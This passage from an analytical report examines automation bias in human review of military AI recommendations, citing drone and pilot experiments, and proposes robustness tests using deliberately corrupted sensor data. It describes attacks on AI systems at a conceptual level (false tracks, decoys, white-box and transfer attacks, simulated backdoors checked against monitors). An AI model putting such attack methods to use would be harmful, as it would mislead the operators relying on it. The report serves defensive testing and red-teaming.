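Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026), in *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, gave people less time. With funding from Britain's defence laboratory, they put 17 participants in a virtual-reality drone flight over a dimly lit landscape. A coloured marker showed whether an AI considered each object a target, and participants had 2.5 seconds to decide for themselves. In some blocks the AI's colour appeared at once, and in others about a second later:

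| | AI correct | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Instant advice | 87.1% of answers right | 50.2% |
| Delayed advice | 90.3% | 61.1% |

Baker and colleagues conclude that people given instant advice comply before they have looked properly. The experiment can't fully rule out other causes, because the instant AI was also less reliable (78% against 90%). The paper is also inconsistent about whether the workload changed between blocks. Still, wrong advice greatly reduced performance in both conditions.

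Adding reviewers did not reliably correct wrong advice that came instantly. When the answers of eight people who had received such advice were combined, the group was right only 74.1% of the time, because its members tended to make the same mistakes. With delayed advice, groups of eight were always right. However, that result rests on few trials, since an AI that is right 90% of the time would have given each person only about 15 wrong cues, and the groups were simulated on a computer. A centre that wants independent judgments should probably ask its officers for their own assessments before showing them the software's.

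### What operators know that the software does not

The case for human review is that operators know things that are not in the data. An experienced officer might immediately spot the mistake in Claude's example, the wrong sensor for the weather. Claude concluded that the Air Force would need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future".

*Beyond Recommendations* (2024) reports a small demonstration of this, in which airline pilots had to choose an airport for a diversion. In one scenario the AI system and the airline both favoured Hanover, but a careful pilot would also have considered the traffic there. Only one of the eight pilots without AI support chose Hanover without considering traffic. In the three groups that each used a different version of the system, six, four and three out of eight pilots did so. In the group that received outright recommendations, three pilots ignored them,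 and two of them had considered traffic.

Pilots who used their own knowledge resisted the system's recommendations, but the system also seems to have made other pilots less likely to use theirs. Even when it made no recommendation, its red highlighting drew pilots' attention to slightly wet runways that they considered safe. With eight pilots in each group, the exact numbers are not reliable.

Skill also helps. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults, including the comparison group for the cadets, and found that people who did better in the practice rounds were generally less likely to change their answers later.

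Context is most useful against false data when it comes from outside the corrupted feed. The weather expert who doubted the temperature spike at Charles de Gaulle could compare it with the humidity readings. An officer who knows that a bridge is down might doubt a report of missile launchers on the far side. Officers would find it harder to recognise months of staged flights as a deception, because they have watched the same flights as the software and may now regard them as routine.

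Overruling the software can also be a mistake. Kahn and colleagues cite the American cruiser USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. By their account, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. A centre should therefore want its officers to overrule the software when it is wrong, and encouraging them to overrule it more often could do harm.

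### Four things to measure

A test of robustness would alter some of the data on purpose and record what happens to the decisions. Four measurements would cover most of what a centre needs to know:

| Measure | What testers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions reversed per altered report | How often one altered report changes the decision | 38.4% of raids, if testers suppress the most damaging report |
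| Time to detection | How long it takes software or staff to notice, at a stated rate of false alarms | About three minutes for a radar whose errors all shift by one standard deviation |
| Cost of the defence on clean data | Extra errors, delay or expense when nobody attacks | 29% higher expected cost if the patrol launches on a single high report |
| Recovery | How long estimates stay wrong after the attack ends | Three hourly reports in the patrol example |

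The result in the first row depends heavily on which reports testers alter. If they pick one of the three sensors at random and make it report low, they reverse the decision in only 25.6% of raids. A test with random faults would therefore make the centre look safer than it is. Testers should also report the decision margins, because any system would look robust on problems with wide margins.

Detecting a corrupted recommendation is of little use after the decision has been made. Detection within three minutes would be fast enough for a plan that takes effect the next day, but might be too slow for a scramble order.

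The hourly patrol model can almost fully recover from an altered report if genuine ones follow. When an altered report cuts the probability of a raid from 0.92 to 0.42, three genuine high reports raise it to 0.95, compared with 0.96 if there had been no attack. By contrast, false records in a training archive can do harm until someone finds and removes them.

Testers could measure what human review adds by running the same altered problems through the software alone and through crews that use it. They would also need to include unaltered problems and count how often crews reject sound recommendations, because a crew that rejected everything would catch every attack. DASH already compares crews with and without software, so the main addition would be false data. Staff could introduce a false track by hand, as they did with the weather, but without announcing it. ExecutiveGov describes an Air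 Force program that runs competing companies' tools in one testing environment, which could presumably feed them all the same false track.

Such a test would need more than the 20 or so problems in DASH 2. Even if a crew caught the false data in all 20 altered problems, its long-run miss rate could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level.

### The National Academies' findings and the work since

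*AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), a U.S. National Academies report on how the Air Force tests AI, includes a chapter on corrupted data. One of the chapter's main findings is that most published attacks assume unrestricted access to the model, which ordinary military security would probably prevent. It also found that research relies on standard datasets that poorly represent real operations, and that defences tend to fail against new attacks. Finally, it found that the effect of attacks on people and AI working together was not well understood.

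The finding about access is a fair criticism of much of the research, including the white-box attack on the weather model GenCast. But according to the same chapter, an attacker can develop an attack on an accessible model and use it against a secret one. Camouflage and decoys don't require access to the model.

The committee also recommended "zero trust" for all Air Force AI systems. Under this approach, every user, device and program has to prove its identity and its right to each piece of data, even inside the network. Authentication does nothing to stop decoys, so the chapter is too optimistic when it suggests that zero trust would cover much, if not all, of what an attacker could target.

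The committee's advice on testing is more convincing. It recommends that red teams, groups that play the attacker, look for weaknesses and that evaluators test systems against whatever the red teams find. Because nobody can try every possible trigger for a backdoor attack, it says testers should simulate such an attack, make the model fail, and check whether the monitor detects the failure. The committee also asked the Air Force to fund research on how much ordinary performance a system loses when engineers make it more robust, and on defences that include direct human intervention.

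Researchers have since measured that loss many times, but mostly on civilian data. The experiments with cadets and drone operators have begun to provide the missing evidence on human behaviour. In both, however, the researchers made the advice itself wrong and did not trace a false sensor report through the software to the person who had to approve the result.

DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, has also set up a programme called SABER to build a red team for battlefield AI systems. A Pentagon directive of January 2023, quoted by the National Academies, requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to be tested under realistic conditions, including "potential adversary action". That rule may not cover software that only recommends a plan, even if a commander relies on it to choose a target.

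Wargames could also test these systems, but they have trouble with uncertainty of any kind. Eliahu Niewood, who directs the Air Force's studies and analysis, said on 30 November 2026 that the fog of war "is not something we really know how to incorporate", even for the American side. *How AI Will Change the Way the Air Force Does Wargames* (Losey, 2026) reports that Niewood hopes AI-simulated commanders will help, and that the service also plans to use AI to play the enemy. A simulated enemy that could plant false data would test these systems much better than one that only moves its forces.

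The official accounts of the 2025 experiments omit most of what an outsider would need to judge human review, including how many battle managers took part, how often they rejected a recommendation, and how often they were right to do so. The Air Force may have run tests with corrupted data without disclosing them. The National Academies advised it to classify some of this research, partly because an adversary's systems may have the same weaknesses.
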